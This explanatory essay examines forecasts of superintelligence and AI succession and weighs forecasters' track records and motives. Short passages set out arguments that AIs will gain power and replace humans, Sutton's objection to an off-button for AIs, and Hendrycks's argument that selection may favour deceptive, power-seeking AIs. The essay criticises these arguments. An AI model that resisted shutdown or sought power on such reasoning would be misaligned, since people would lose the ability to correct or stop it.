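Countries can limit a technology without a common government. Under a 1987 treaty, they have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The most advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, so a few governments could severely restrict the supply of these chips. Those governments would have to give up large profits and military advantages, so a halt is unlikely but not impossible.

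The argument doesn't depend on Sutton's prediction that researchers will discover how intelligence works. Developers already build highly capable systems without understanding them well, and could build superintelligent ones the same way. Sutton also expects that developers won't stop at the human level, which is well supported for particular skills. Within about ten years of beating the world champion, chess programs were far stronger than any human player, without an intelligence explosion. It is less certain that developers will pass the human level in work that nobody can grade automatically, but they have strong reasons to keep trying.

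Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. This is the gorilla analogy with the word "inevitably" added, and it has the same gap, because Sutton doesn't explain how machines would acquire property, permissions or weapons if their owners tried to stop them. The phrase "over time" also protects the claim from refutation, since its defenders can answer any counterexample by asking people to wait longer.

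The four steps, if true, establish that humans will lose power, but not that humans will disappear. Sutton also says the successors could be either AIs or AI-augmented humans, which are very different outcomes.

### Should anyone want a successor?

Forecasting succession is different from approving of it. Russell considers a loss of control possible and wants to prevent it, while someone else might hope for succession but doubt it will happen.

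Sutton expects AIs to replace humans, and he approves. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". This misses the point, because people who object to human extinction are worried about the people who would be killed, not their DNA. By comparing AIs to children, Sutton also assumes that AIs have interests that matter morally. Even if they do, parents who love a violent child still want some way to stop the child from killing people.

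Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, approves of AI succeeding humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on this idea in New York in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool, Faggella answered that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. According to the article, these "successionists" regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution, and believe that it could become morally superior to humans.

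Faggella's ideal depends on people being able to recognise a worthy successor, though not on any forecast. He wants the successor to be conscious, for example, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and a mistake could be permanent. Moral superiority would also be a strange reason to replace anyone. Being kinder than your neighbours doesn't give you a right to their houses, and a morally better being would presumably care that most humans want to go on living.

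Evolution supports the successionists' case less than they think. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave more descendants in their environment, and intelligence is only one such trait. Bacteria have lived alongside more intelligent organisms for hundreds of millions of years, and they outweigh all animals combined many times over. Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same ancestors, and both still exist.

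Evolutionary reasoning is more useful when it includes a mechanism. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems vary, that developers base new ones on old ones, and that companies and armies keep the versions that help them compete. He infers that the systems most likely to spread may be those that deceive people and gain power, which he presents as a danger to avoid. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on decisions about what to build, buy and use, so laws and customers can change which systems spread.

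We can't derive a date from Hendrycks's mechanism, because the speed of selection depends on how strongly companies and armies compete and how quickly they replace their systems. The mechanism also couldn't show that the winners deserved to win. Smallpox was very well adapted to spreading among people, yet nobody thinks health workers wronged it by eradicating it in the 1970s.

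## How accurate have the predictors and the sceptics been?

Some of these predictions had dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Kurzweil's are the easiest to check, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains hundreds of separate statements about life in 2009 and 2019.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Armstrong and colleagues divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them from true to false. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because 2009 seemed to be a round figure, ten years after publication. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements.

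| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Part of the gap between his scores and the volunteers' could come from how each side divided up the text and how generously it read words like "common". But *Assessing Kurzweil* describes a second group of volunteers who were even harsher than the first and found 30% of the statements true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues consider the first group's figure of 42% impressive for such specific forecasts. They conclude that Kurzweil's model of steadily improving computers deserves more trust than his judgement, because someone who scores himself so generously is not learning from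 his mistakes.

The percentages depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, so a wrong forecast counted as half right. Many of the statements also depend on each other, so a single mistake about displays can make a dozen of them false.

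All the assessors agreed on five of the statements about 2019, and rated them all false. These were mostly about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eyes, or a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil also expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes. One reader of the results thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Automatic transcription and translation, for example, had become good enough for everyday conversation only shortly before the deadline. This is some evidence in his favour on the ability claim, which is mostly about software.

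Some of Ray Kurzweil's defenders say that the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, which would make him early rather than wrong. If so, he may always be about ten years early, or everything may take twice as long as he expects. Both explanations fit the 2009 predictions, but his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 if he is always ten years early, and by 2039 if everything takes twice as long. The same adjustments would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. There is no strong reason to apply either one to that date, because his errors were not uniform.

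A prediction should also count as "early" only if it comes true within a set time. Most of Kurzweil's statements describe technologies that will stay in use once people adopt them, so without a limit his score will tend to rise however long adoption takes. Two of the statements became true within months of the deadline, when the pandemic moved most teaching and meetings online. The technology had been available for years, as Kurzweil predicted, but he was wrong to expect that people would choose it over meeting in person.

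### Ninety-five timelines

Wang and Potter's database contains 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 give a date for human-level AI. Over a third of the 95 put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, which is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember to check. Predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and did not converge over time. Forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

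Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' forecasts were no different from anyone else's, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data did not record whether a predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person had reached the prediction, and one of these, "expert authority", had 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper. That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons went into the other group. I. J. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks all appeared in both groups, so the paper was partly comparing people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

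Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, though each is small. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. The wide spread of dates remains after the correction, because it didn't depend on the misread column. The clustering also remains, except among people outside the field. The clustering is a reason to give these dates little weight, but not a reason to think that AI is far away, because someone who predicts it "in twenty years" every year will eventually be right.

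### Turing, Good and Vinge

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. A good home computer in 2000 did have about a billion bits of working memory, but no program of that year came close to playing that well. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that excused its odd answers and poor English. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk for five minutes to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The participants took the model for the human 73% of the time.

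Turing's prediction was therefore about 25 years too early by the stricter standard. But in a 1952 radio discussion he said that a machine would not stand any chance in a harder test, with no questions barred, for at least 100 years. That forecast may turn out to have been too pessimistic.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed. He had said only that such a machine was more probable than not, so one failure doesn't prove that his reasoning was bad. But the forecast was not close, since no such machine existed even 25 years after his deadline.

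Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. Machines already surpass people at some of the work he had in mind, but he also expected the human era to end shortly after machines surpassed people. A fair assessment in 2030 will have to judge the two predictions separately.

### The sceptics' record

Dreyfus's 1965 paper was right on several specific points. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing that the programs of his day would fail on ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects. He also noticed a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. The field went through that cycle more than once in the following decades.

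Dreyfus's mistake was to treat the limits of existing programs as limits of computers. He wrote that the boundary "may be near", that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Ordinary digital computers now do what he thought they couldn't, using methods that nobody had developed in 1965. Those methods support part of his case, because neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues advise ignoring this and judging him by what he wrote at the time. Kurzweil's reviews of his own predictions should be treated the same way.

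Dreyfus is also famous partly because later events supported his view. Armstrong and colleagues point out that outsiders who contradict a field are usually wrong, and that in 1965 little distinguished him from other such outsiders.

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has been more systematic. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well but that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

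Brooks often predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he is correct if it happens late or never. These predictions were safer than Kurzweil's, which had to come true on time. But they did contradict what many companies were promising in 2018, which was driverless taxis and trips around the Moon within a few years. Brooks's predictions that gave a latest date were riskier, and some were wrong. He expected private companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies had stopped flying to build new vehicles and the other paused its flights in January.

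Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for technologies that seem to have arrived early but are not quite what their makers promised. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already, but Brooks doesn't count this as a miss because Waymo's staff can send instructions to a stuck car. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he allows remote help for another prediction, that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. This makes the prediction easier to disprove. He has nevertheless marked it correct 18 months early, since Waymo planned to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to expand fivefold in a year.

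He is probably right about that, but he has underestimated rapid growth before. He says he did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018, would have launched 582 times eight years later.

His best-known success in AI is more doubtful. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. But language models are deep-learning systems. If Waymo's taxis don't count as driverless because people help them, language models, judged that strictly, shouldn't count as something beyond deep learning.

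Most of the predictions he has got right are about cars, rockets and robots. They show that he is good at judging how slowly machines spread through the physical world, but they have little bearing on whether machines can outthink people. His main forecasts on that question are still open. One is that no robot before 2050 will understand its own existence, or that of humans, in the way a six-year-old understands humans.

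### Forecasts about mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks being forecast, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in about 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems had perfect scores a year later.

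Both groups were also too pessimistic about three other AI tests. The same people were far too optimistic about clean energy, so they did not distrust technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In August and September 2025, *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematics problems. The experts gave about a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. By November 2026 AI had helped to solve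 two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), would still be open. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't meet the first condition. The median date among the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

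People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also close on most of the other benchmarks. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

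### How expert surveys have moved

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

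| Survey year | Researchers surveyed | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Other researchers in the same surveys answered a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their expected date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close, so the gap of about seventy years between the two answers suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

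The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who were asked for the probability that machines could do every task by given years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who were asked to name the year for given probabilities put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift was still real, because the predicted dates also became earlier among people who were asked the same form of the question.

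*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or returning to the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The table gives some support to both readings. The predicted time until AGI fell from 38 years to 24 in a single year, which should not have happened if researchers were only following the habit, but 24 years is within the usual range.

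LEAP, which began in 2025, can track changes of opinion more closely because it questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. In April and May 2026 they answered a question about AGI. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

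The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance falls between 2050 and 2065. LEAP asked different people a different question from the 2023 survey, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic. Both surveys, however, put the experts' date 24 years away.

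The panel's views have changed only slightly. Experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and at 8.06 nine months later. A score of 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Superforecasters raised their rating more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some of the panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that task length would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take at least two and a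 half years to double again. METR's data showed no sign of such an abrupt slowdown, though one is possible.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, but reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report.

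### How much can a track record show?

The best evidence on this question comes from the 2022 tournament, though only 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. On these, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy was also unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, people who expected machines to do everything better than humans by 2030 were likewise about as accurate as those who expected it later.

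Several correct forecasts can also provide little more evidence than one if they all depend on the same trend. On the tournament's four AI tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single test, they favour the experts by only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. This is still evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI, but it should change a confident person's mind much less than odds of 65 to 1 would.

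Kurzweil's bet with Kapor ends in 2029. The period Vinge gave for his prediction ends in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions also resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

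## Do the motives and beliefs of the predictors count against their predictions?

Track records leave much of the disagreement unresolved, so some critics examine the forecasters' motives and beliefs instead. They argue that people predict the end of human primacy because they long to escape death, have inherited an ideology, or gain money and power from the prediction.

### Ancient prophecy and modern forecasts

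In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. He finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in the modern books: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies in which to live there. The alienation appears in Moravec's complaint about the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" when a person dies. The new world is cyberspace, and uploading supplies the new body. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), Geraci adds that they treat evolution as guaranteeing the outcome, much as the earlier believers treated God's plan.

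For a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robot enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, though the survey was advertised on robotics websites and so probably attracted keen readers. The ideas were therefore well known, but the engineering did not depend on them.

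Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes these stories is a comparison with Japan. Shinto priests performed rituals when some Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese engineers were building similar machines, but their religious traditions did not lead them to expect an escape from the body.

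The religious parallel is strongest for uploading and immortality, and much weaker for the claim that machines will outperform people. Whatever Moravec's hopes for the technology, his estimate of how fast a cheap computer would be in the 2020s was about right. In 2010 Geraci avoided judging whether the predictions were accurate, but in *Engineering Prophecies*, written in 2018, he argued that the parallel makes them doubtful because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. This is an outside view, and it depends on classing the forecasts with religious visions rather than with Moore's law. Geraci conceded that measured progress is a better basis for a forecast than a religious vision. He also doubted that software for suggesting email replies would lead to godlike machines. It hasn't led to them, but language software has since advanced much further than the comparison with prophecy would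 have suggested.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

In a 2024 paper in First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The name stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread minds through space, and rationalists here are members of an online community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good by calculation, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents the paper as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal.

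Gebru and Torres argue that this family of ideologies descends from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling heredity. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their division of eugenics into two waves. In the first, movements and governments tried to control who had children. In the second, from the late twentieth century, new technology let parents choose their children's traits. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The ideologies also share people, such as Nick Bostrom, who helped organise transhumanism and later influenced the longtermists.

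Critics reply that the label lumps together people who disagree. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the paper, acknowledges that many people working on AI don't know about these connections and that not every adherent holds all the views. This concession makes the claim more plausible as history, but it also means that you can infer little from the label about what a particular forecaster believes.

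The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that Gebru and Torres treat each movement as if it automatically descended from the one before. Even direct descent wouldn't make a prediction false. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both committed eugenicists, created much of modern statistics, and medical researchers still use their methods because the methods work.

The history is more relevant to what people value and how they define intelligence. In 2023 Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, using a definition of intelligence from a 1994 editorial that also made claims about IQ differences between racial groups. That origin is a good reason to ask whether the definition suits machines, or even people. But a poor definition of intelligence doesn't affect whether a proof that Claude wrote passes a computer check.

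### Becker and a hostile reviewer

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly that Silicon Valley's billionaires present their hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies as forecasts. He says these hopes appeal to them because they reduce every problem to a technical one and promise endless growth. Becker thinks most of humanity's greatest problems are social. He supports his case with interviews and technical objections to the plans. For example, he argues that people would be more likely to survive on Earth, even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, than in the Mars base Elon Musk wants, because everyone on Mars would die without supplies from Earth.

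The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) attacks the book in *The penalty of Adams*, a review posted on the PhilSci Archive. He answers that a Mars base would need supplies only at first and could later become independent. Engineers can investigate how long that would take without knowing Musk's or Becker's motives.

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. The accusation works only if the regulation is meant solely to prevent superintelligence itself. Even if superintelligence is impossible, a company trying to build it can waste electricity or release a dangerous product.

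Becker called some futurists "kept" by the leaders of Silicon Valley. Ćirković replies that Becker is also kept, since he acknowledges a grant from a billionaire's foundation, and accuses him of stoking envy and promoting socialism. Ćirković objects to this kind of argument when Becker makes it, and it is no stronger against a sceptic. Their funding doesn't make Becker wrong about Mars or the futurists wrong about AI.

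### Forecasts as a bid for power

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that the leaders of AI companies warn of a catastrophe, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and thereby win money and freedom from ordinary regulation. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI's talk of saving humanity gave way to its investors' interests once the two conflicted.

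The episode is good evidence about who controlled OpenAI but weak evidence about why people expect superintelligence, because Turing and Good expected machines to surpass people long before anyone could invest in an AI company. O'Sullivan also argues that the habit of placing human-level AI five to twenty years away serves the companies, but most of the older forecasts with that range came from people with no investment to justify.

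O'Sullivan also claims that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms such as surveillance at work. In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more afraid of that risk but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Legislators, who have limited time, could still be distracted. But O'Sullivan's main American example is a 2023 executive order that placed special duties on developers of the largest models. President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, so fear of superintelligence did not have a secure influence on American policy.

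His strongest point is that even if a company is right that superintelligence is coming, it doesn't follow that the company should decide how, or whether, to build it.

### How a forecast changes its own chances

Sociologists who study expectations in science treat a public forecast as a cause of later events as well as a description of them. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement:

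1. Someone announces that a technology is possible and important.
2. Companies and governments set aside money for it, and researchers move into the field.
3. The people who took the money must now show progress, and their rivals must join in or risk falling behind.
4. If the technology is possible, the extra work makes it arrive sooner.

Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps based on the expected rate of improvement, and their suppliers planned to meet them. O'Sullivan describes the same process in AI, where investors invest because AGI seems near and researchers join the companies they think are building the future. He adds that other approaches to AI lose support, which narrows the range of possible futures.

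The fourth step doesn't always follow. In 2003, the United States Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a proposed nanotechnology programme. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with persuading Congress to double its spending on the field, though scientists and companies were lobbying too. More than twenty years later, nobody has built the robots that Kurzweil expects to enter the brain. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded with money from Google and others, attracted more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places in its first graduate programme, which shows that a forecast can attract many people but isn't evidence that it is true.

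This theory therefore doesn't support scepticism about machine ability. If larger computers do produce better AI, a forecast that persuades investors to buy them makes itself more likely to come true. But the theory does undermine the claim that the outcome is "inevitable", since people who stopped believing the forecast could stop funding the work. It also implies that investors' confidence isn't independent evidence for the forecasts. Noah Smith cites the huge rise in spending on computing power as a reason to expect rapid progress. That spending will buy real chips, but investors are spending partly because they have read forecasts like his.

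### What does a motive do to the evidence?

Suppose you think a claim about AI has a 50% chance of being true, and an expert then endorses it. If she would endorse it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, her endorsement should raise your confidence to 80%. If the endorsement instead comes from an executive who would endorse the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 80% when it is false, because endorsing it helps to sell shares, your confidence should rise only to about 53%.

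The executive's motive means that the endorsement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against the claim either. The motive also doesn't affect any argument or measurement that the executive provides and others can check. Motives matter most for unexplained judgements, such as Pachocki's reference to internal results. By the same reasoning, we should give more weight to statements that a company would rather not make, such as OpenAI's admission that its agents often needed human help with long tasks.

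Motives also affect which forecasts people hear. Morris (2026), in *VET*, cites research showing that traditional and social media amplify extreme and negative stories. If 100 of 1,000 forecasts were dramatic, and editors published half of the dramatic ones but only one in twenty of the others, readers would see 50 dramatic forecasts and 45 ordinary ones. They might conclude that most forecasters expect upheaval. Surveys reduce this problem by asking a whole field, though only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied.

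### People who warn at their own expense

Even warnings of disaster can help an AI company. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that investors will pay trillion-dollar valuations only if they believe AI will transform the economy. According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review of his book, he thinks apocalyptic warnings help persuade investors of this because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

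This can't explain everyone who gives such warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the chance of doom above 95% and, as Arc reports, want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. A ban would destroy the business of the companies that Doctorow has in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said that it would let former employees keep their shares.)

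Willingness to lose money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also have interests of their own, since they work for an institute that raises money to address the danger they describe.

Sceptics have interests too. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit rules and logic as well as neural networks, so he would look better if the present approach failed. Writers, teachers and scholars, O'Sullivan among them, do the kind of work that language models imitate, so they may have jobs and status to protect. Scepticism also sells books and newsletters. *Strange Stability* (2026) says that any argument between experts about the science of AI is also a fight over money and influence. If so, a reader who dismissed every interested party would have to dismiss almost everyone.

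*Strange Stability* also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which countries have used so rarely that policymakers had to rely on experts' speculation about the consequences. The comparison fits forecasts that machines will seize control, which nobody can test by waiting for examples. It fits forecasts of ability less well, because outsiders can test each new model within days of its release.

### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

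The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris's VET framework can be used to compare these camps without guessing at anyone's motives. It rates each camp on valence (whether it presents AI as good or bad), effectiveness (how capable it considers AI) and trajectory (how quickly it expects AI to improve, spread and affect society).

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
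|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor |

People who hype AI and people who predict doom differ only in whether they expect its effects to be good or bad, which supports Gebru and Torres's view that the two sides share many assumptions. Evidence that AI is improving more slowly than expected would therefore count against both sides. People who predict doom and people who deny that AI will become so powerful agree that AI is bad but disagree about nearly everything else, so someone's dislike of AI companies is a poor guide to what that person predicts.

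Morris notices an apparent conflict within denial, whose supporters often say both that AI doesn't work and that people will adopt it so quickly that it does harm. Her own framework can resolve this, because trajectory includes both how fast the technology improves and how fast it spreads. Both claims can be true if, for example, employers replace good workers with a bad program. One of her replies to denial is weak for the same reason. She points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but this shows how fast it spread rather than how well it worked. Her other examples, such as AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, are much better evidence that AI works.

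The framework has no dimension for control. Smith and Pachocki would get similar ratings for effectiveness and trajectory, though they disagree about whether people can stay in charge. A rating also doesn't show who is right. Morris regards normalcy as the least extreme of the four but still thinks its supporters underestimate the speed of change.

### Weighing an interested forecast

Suppose the head of an AI company says that machines will outperform people at most intellectual work within two years, and that only companies like his can keep them safe. The first claim is about ability, so a reader can look at independent tests instead of relying on his opinion. If those tests show rapid progress, his wish to sell shares is no reason to ignore them. But if he relies on results he won't release, that motive is a good reason to give his prediction little weight.

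The second statement deserves more suspicion, because no test yet shows who could keep such machines safe, and he would gain power if people believed him. A critic who says that the machines will never be dangerous, and whose only evidence is their makers' greed, deserves the same suspicion. The sociological critique generally matters more for claims about power and replacement than for claims about ability, because forecasters have fewer measurements to support the claims about power and replacement and rely more on readers trusting their judgement.
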